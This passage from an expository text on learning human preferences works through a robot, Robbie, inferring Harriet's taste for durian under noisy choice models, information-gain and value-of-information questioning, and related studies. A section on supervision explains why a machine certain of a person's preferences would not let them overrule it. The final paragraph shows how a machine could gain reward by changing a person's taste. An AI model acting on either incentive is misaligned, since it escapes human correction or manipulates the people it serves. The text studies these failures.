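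Another method is to treat β as unknown. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a robot keeps a joint posterior over the person's preferences and β, as Robbie did for Harriet's taste and her belief about the café.

Suppose someone keeps pushing a robot's arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table, but none of the robot's candidate preferences includes distance to the table. The pushes look nearly random under every candidate, so the probability shifts towards low values of β. The robot can take this as a sign that its candidates leave out something the person wants. A low β also gives each push less weight, which keeps the robot from drawing firm conclusions.

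In the case of the empty tub, the β that best fits Harriet's purchases is about 0.03 instead of 0.2. With β fixed at 0.03, the odds that she dislikes durian are about 2 to 1 after 20 visits, rather than 1,000 to 1. The lower β only delays the error, since the odds would exceed 1,000 to 1 after about 200 visits.

Neither check would catch the observer who misread the ten refusals, because that observer expects Harriet to keep declining durian, and she does. Her consistency would even raise the estimate of β, making her look like a careful chooser. If she dislikes durian, ten refusals in a row are about six times as probable with β = 1 as with β = 0.2. Bobu and colleagues recognise that a person may want something that is not on the robot's list, while the robot can still explain their behaviour fairly well with what is on it. The longer the list, the more often this will happen, and only more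 varied evidence can reveal the error. Tests of this kind can never detect some errors, such as the explanation that Harriet hates durian and always tries to get what she hates.

### Allowing for several kinds of person

An observer who cannot be sure which sensor model is right can include more than one. Suppose Robbie thinks there is a 90 percent chance that Harriet knows her taste and chooses with β = 0.2. The remaining 10 percent goes to the possibility that she has had a single spoonful and acts on it every time. She would then decline all ten times with probability 0.2 if she likes durian and 0.7 if she does not. Robbie averages over the two kinds of person:

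P(ten refusals | likes) = 0.9 × 0.119¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

P(ten refusals | dislikes) = 0.9 × 0.832¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.21

The probability that she likes durian is now 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.21), or about 9 percent, instead of four in a billion. Even if Robbie had assigned the single spoonful a probability of only 1 percent, this probability would have been about 1 percent.

More data now helps as well. Someone who knew her taste and chose with β = 0.2 would occasionally buy durian by mistake, so a long run of refusals suggests that Harriet is relying on a single spoonful. After 30 refusals, the probability that she likes durian rises to 0.21, close to the correct 0.222. This works only if Robbie knows β. If Harriet might also be someone who knows her taste and almost never slips, the refusals don't distinguish that person from one relying on a single bad spoonful, and the answer still depends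 on the prior. Robbie's hypotheses must also include the possibility that she tried only a single spoonful.

### Uncertainty and human supervision

Overconfidence also affects whether a machine lets people overrule it. In simulations by Benavoli and colleagues, machines that kept only a best estimate of a person's preferences never let the person decide, and the paper proves why. A machine whose only goal is the person's benefit always does at least as well by letting them choose as by deciding itself, provided they never make mistakes. If they sometimes do, a machine that is certain of their preferences never does best by letting them choose, so uncertainty is necessary for the machine to remain under supervision. This holds whether people choose at random between options they can barely tell apart or decline to choose between them.

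Uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose Robbie can bring Harriet durian, bring her vanilla, or ask which she wants. Harriet knows which she prefers and answers with β = 0.2. Robbie brings whatever she says.

| Probability that she likes durian | Bring durian | Bring vanilla | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −7.1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | +1.0 | 0 | +3.7 |
| 0.9 | +8.2 | 0 | +7.8 |
| 1 | +10.0 | 0 | +8.8 |

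Asking is best when the probability is between about 0.13 and 0.85. Outside that range, Robbie expects the harm from Harriet's mistakes to outweigh the benefit of her answer. If answering also takes Harriet some effort, the range shrinks. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when answering takes effort, a machine that is certain will not consult even a person who never makes mistakes.

Their proof assumes that the person and the machine both know how noisy the person's choices are, so it does not cover a machine with a wrong sensor model. Such a machine can represent its uncertainty but greatly underestimate it. After 20 visits to the shop with the empty tub, Robbie puts the probability that Harriet likes durian below 1 in 1,000, so Robbie brings her vanilla without asking. Since she does like durian, asking would have been worth 8.8 units to her.

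Whether estimating β from Harriet's purchases solves this problem depends on how Robbie interprets the result. With β at 0.03, the probability that she likes durian is about 0.33. If Robbie takes the low β to mean that he has misunderstood her situation, and still expects her to answer a direct question with β = 0.2, asking is worth 2 units, so he asks. If he takes it to mean that she is careless, he expects her answer to be nearly random too. Asking then seems to be worth −0.5 units, so he brings her vanilla again.

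## Which observation should the observer seek next?

So far, Robbie has mostly learned from whatever Harriet happened to do. He can also ask her a question, wait to see what she buys next, or offer her a spoonful of durian. He can first use his posterior to estimate how much each option is likely to help.

### Information gain and value of information

One way to compare possible observations is by how much uncertainty they would remove. *Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits:

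H(θ) = −Σ P(θ) log₂ P(θ)

It is 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. The *expected information gain* of a query q is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the response r:

IG(q) = H(θ) − Σ P(r | q) H(θ | r, q)

The same number comes from looking at the response instead of the preferences:

IG(q) = H(r | q) − Σ P(θ) H(r | θ, q)

A good question makes the first term large and the second small. The first term is large when the observer cannot predict the answer, and the second is small when anyone who knew the person's preferences could predict it.

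The value of information depends instead on what the observer will do with the answer. If d stands for a possible decision, then

VOI(q) = Σ P(r | q) max EU(d | r, q) − max EU(d)

where each maximum is the expected utility of the best decision, with or without the answer. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, also gives each question a cost, which covers the person's time and effort. A question is worth asking on its own only if its value exceeds its cost.

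An observation can score high on one measure and low on the other. If Robbie has no idea whether Harriet likes mango, her truthful answer would give him one bit of information. But the shop does not sell mango, so the answer has no value for today's purchase.

They can also disagree about repeated observations of the same kind. Suppose Harriet tastes several spoonfuls of durian before she buys, with independent errors from one spoonful to the next. As before, each spoonful is pleasant with probability 0.8 if she likes durian and 0.3 if she does not.

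| Spoonful | Information gained | Expected utility afterwards | Increase in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.19 bits | 2.80 | 1.80 |
| Second | 0.14 bits | 2.84 | 0.04 |
| Third | 0.12 bits | 3.62 | 0.78 |

The second spoonful gives three quarters as much information as the first, but it has almost no value to Harriet. If the first was unpleasant, she will buy vanilla whatever the second tastes like. If the first was pleasant and the second is not, the probability that she likes durian falls to 0.432, just below the break-even point of 0.444, so she switches to vanilla but gains only 0.22 units. The third spoonful is worth much more because it settles these near ties between durian and vanilla. Full knowledge of her taste would give her an expected utility of 5.

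If she lost 0.3 units for each spoonful, the second would not be worth taking by itself, but the second and third together would be. A *myopic* observer, who considers only the next observation, would stop after the first.

### Finding the uncertain step

Robbie can learn about Harriet's taste through her reactions, her beliefs and her choices. The table shows what different observations are worth to him if he has to bring her one cone and starts with even odds. Harriet answers truthfully, tells him how any new spoonful tasted, and buys with β = 0.2.

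| Harriet's experience of durian | Ask what she thinks of it | Watch her buy once | Offer a spoonful after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| One spoonful, which Robbie did not see | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Many cones | 4 | 2.7 | 0 |

The best query depends on which step between Harriet's taste and Robbie's record is uncertain. If Harriet has never tasted durian and has no other clue whether she likes it, Robbie learns nothing by asking her, however honest she is, so she needs to taste a spoonful first. If she has eaten it many times, she learns nothing new from a spoonful, and Robbie should just ask. If Robbie used the camera that misreads one purchase in ten to watch her buy a cone, he may do best to check the till receipt, which is worth about 0.65 units.

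An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, apply similar reasoning to home assistants. An assistant might give a 50 percent chance that someone wants the blinds closed because it has no data about that person, or because the person has closed the blinds on half of a hundred similar afternoons. In the first case it should ask. In the second, more questions may never produce a firm prediction, so it could choose an action that is easy to undo. If the uncertainty comes from a faulty sensor, it could wait for another reading. An and colleagues propose this design but do not test it, and the assistant would need a good model of each case to tell them apart.

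### From medical decisions to sequences of questions

Computer scientists first used the value of information to choose questions about a person's utilities when a full interview would take too long. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) studied prenatal testing. A pregnant woman can have one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities, or neither. Both raise the risk of miscarriage, and the riskier one is more accurate and can be done earlier. The best choice depends heavily on how she feels about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome, so a uniform rule, such as testing everyone over 35, rarely suits all women.

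The model had 108 possible outcomes. Instead of finding the utility of each, the program started with a prior based on other women's utilities and repeated these steps:

1. Find the best plan for the woman, given the current probabilities.
2. Estimate how much utility she would lose, on average, by following this plan instead of the one that is truly best for her. Stop if the loss is small enough.
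3. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest value of information and update the probabilities.

Each question offered a choice between one outcome for certain and a gamble that gave the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Chajewska and colleagues prove that when the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the most useful p for choosing between plans is always one at which two plans would be equally good.

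They tested the program on utility functions that an earlier study had collected from 51 women. With a loose stopping rule, the program asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and its advice lowered utility by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A stricter rule raised the average to between 5.9 and 9.0 questions and reduced the loss to between 0.001 and 0.015. The worst case took 16 questions. The answers came from the recorded utilities, so the tests included no mistaken answers.

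Boutilier added an allowance for mistaken answers and a way to plan several questions ahead. In his framework, the unknown utility function is a hidden state, each answer is a noisy observation of it, and making a decision ends the process. He calls the probabilities of the answers a sensor model.

One of his examples shows why planning ahead matters. Six outcomes form a ring. The person loves two neighbouring outcomes, worth about 0.95 each, and cares little for the others, worth about 0.05 each. The program does not know which two the person loves. Each of six risky decisions gives one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability, and a seventh decision guarantees an outcome worth 0.75. Suppose the person says they love a particular outcome. The other loved outcome could be on either side of it, so the best risky decision is worth (0.95 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.725, which is less than the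 guaranteed 0.75. No single answer can change the decision, so a myopic program asks nothing. A second answer can identify the pair and raise the expected utility to 0.95.

Planning further ahead requires much more computation. Boutilier's program did most of it in advance using approximations, but these were so rough that the program sometimes got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

### Comparison questions for robots

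Robots usually ask people to compare two movements. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues developed a method for choosing such questions in 2017, and Erdem Bıyık and colleagues proposed choosing them by information gain in 2019. The robot draws M reward functions from its posterior and works out how each would lead the person to answer. It then picks the pair of movements with the highest

IG(q) ≈ (1/M) Σ Σ P(r | q, θ) log₂ ( M × P(r | q, θ) / Σ P(r | q, θ′) )

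where the sums outside the logarithm run over the answers and the sampled reward functions, and the sum inside it runs over the samples again.

This calculation can mislead the observer if the posterior is wrong. An observer who had concluded from ten refusals that Harriet almost certainly dislikes durian would expect to learn almost nothing by asking her, even if that conclusion was wrong. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses a similar problem. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep the cup upright but forget to keep it away from people. The robot then wrongly infers that distance from people hardly matters, and has to use its first questions to correct this.

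The program uses an existing method to find features of the task that the demonstrations neglected. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant objects have little effect. It then chooses questions by information gain, so they focus on the neglected features. The robot can also tell the person which feature to concentrate on.

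In simulations of a robot arm, averaged over 20 combinations of task and neglected features, the revised prior improved the results by 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8 percent, after four questions. Merker and colleagues also had 12 people answer questions with and without each part of the method. Both the prior and the explanations significantly improved the learned rewards, and combining them helped more than their separate effects would suggest. But the researchers told participants which preferences to teach the robot and told the robot which feature was neglected, so the study did not test whether the method discovers people's own preferences.

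Telling people what to concentrate on also has a drawback. In simulations with one neglected feature, the explanations helped at first, but the results later got worse. The answers showed how people felt about that feature but not how they would trade it off against other features. One participant was unsure how much priority to give it, and another preferred to balance the features themselves.

Sampling from the posterior is harder when the reward function is a neural network. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) used networks with more than 4,000 weights. Their program tracks uncertainty in only 200 directions in which the weights can change together. After each answer, it updates a normal distribution over these directions with an extended Kalman filter, a method engineers use to track moving objects from noisy readings.

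Zhou and Biyik compared the program with four others on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions per task. Overall, it predicted new answers at least as well as any of them. It ran about five times faster than training several separate networks and over 40 times faster than the slowest method. Of the three criteria for choosing questions, only information gain did at least as well as random choice for all five programs.

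Most of the answers came from simulated people who followed the Boltzmann model. None of the programs predicted crowd workers' answers well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to differences between the workers' preferences. The better predictions also did not lead to clearly better behaviour. Robots trained on the rewards from the different programs performed about equally well, which can happen when questions are chosen for how much information the answers would give rather than how much they would improve the robot's behaviour.

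### Questions that people can answer

A question that would be ideal for someone who never makes mistakes can reveal almost nothing when asked of a real person. Suppose Robbie knows that Harriet likes durian and wants to know whether it is worth 4 or 6 units more to her than vanilla. He could ask her to choose between durian alone and vanilla with a gift worth 5 units. If she never made mistakes, her answer would give him 1 bit. With β = 0.2, she chooses correctly only 55 percent of the time, and her answer gives him 0.007 bits. If Robbie instead did not know whether she likes durian, he could ask her to choose between durian and plain vanilla. Her answer would also give him 1 bit if she never made mistakes, but it would still give him 0.41 bits at β = 0.2.

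The formulas handle this correctly if the sensor model makes close choices noisier. Boutilier's model does not, because it gives all questions of the same type the same error rate. Chajewska and colleagues note that people's answers about gambles are least reliable near the point where they are indifferent. Their program mostly avoided this region, using probabilities that were on average 0.21 away from the woman's indifference point over 20 questions.

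People also struggle with questions about things they have not experienced. Hui and Boutilier (2012), in *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, studied a PowerPoint toolbar that suggests text styles. They asked 13 people to compare toolbars from descriptions and screenshots, and had eight others try them before answering. When comparing a reliable toolbar with one that was sometimes excellent and sometimes useless, people in the second group completed ten short tasks with each. Trying the toolbars helped people understand the role of chance and see how useful the suggestions were over a series of tasks, but it took longer. A mixed procedure gave similar answers in less time.

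A person may also reject a good suggestion because checking it is too much work. A programmer might accept a small correction but refuse a better, larger rewrite that would take all day to read. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, published in September, model this with

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ (gain − ρ g(distance))))

Here κ has the same role as β, g(distance) grows with the size of the proposed change, and ρ measures how much large changes burden this person. A refusal can mean that the person dislikes the proposal or that they cannot easily judge it.

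The assistant can learn about ρ from the person's responses to proposed changes. Tiny and enormous changes reveal little about it, because everyone can easily judge the tiny ones and everyone refuses the enormous ones. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the most informative proposal is one that the person will probably reject. In their illustration, a change of size t brings a gain of t and a burden of 0.5t², with κ = 1. The person accepts half of the proposals of size 2, but the most informative size is about 3, which they accept only 17 percent of the time.

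In a simulated task, an assistant had five proposals in which to lead a person to their preferred one of four goals. When large changes were hard to judge, an assistant that planned two proposals ahead succeeded in 51.5 percent of runs, compared with 21.5 percent for one that learned about the person but planned only one ahead. When large changes were easier to judge, planning two ahead brought no benefit.

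A second experiment isolated the reason for the advantage. An assistant that considered how the first response would change its beliefs succeeded in 81.5 percent of runs, compared with 55.5 percent for one that looked equally far ahead but ignored that change. The simulated people followed the same formula that the assistants assumed, so these figures provide little evidence of how real people would respond.

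### Experiences that change the preference

If people answer best about what they have just experienced, it may help for a machine to arrange an experience before asking about it. *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems* (Perrault and Boutilier, 2019) considers a thermostat that asks how much money someone would need to save to accept a slightly warmer room. The person can answer more easily and accurately if the room is, or has recently been, at that temperature. It may therefore be worth warming the room for a while so that the thermostat can ask about it.

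Their model assumes that the experience leaves the person's preferences unchanged. But someone might get used to a warmer room, or come to like durian by eating it. Suppose each helping of durian has a 10 percent chance of turning someone who dislikes it into someone who likes it, and no chance of doing the reverse. After ten helpings, the probability that Harriet likes durian rises from 0.5 to 1 − 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.83. If she likes it by then, there is a 39 percent chance that she did not at the start, so her opinion at that point is poor evidence of her original taste.

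Robbie could look for such changes by comparing people who have had different numbers of helpings. If one helping is enough to show people what they like, learning alone would leave the share of durian lovers the same after one helping as after ten. With these numbers, changes in taste would raise the share from 55 percent after one helping to 83 percent after ten.

The possibility that Harriet's taste will change also distorts the value of information. If Robbie scores the ten helpings by how much Harriet will enjoy her next cone, ignoring what she suffers while eating them, their expected utility is 0.83 × 10 = 8.3. Perfect knowledge of her original taste would give only 5. The other 3.3 units come from changing her taste, so a machine that counts them has a reason to keep feeding her durian even after it knows she dislikes it.
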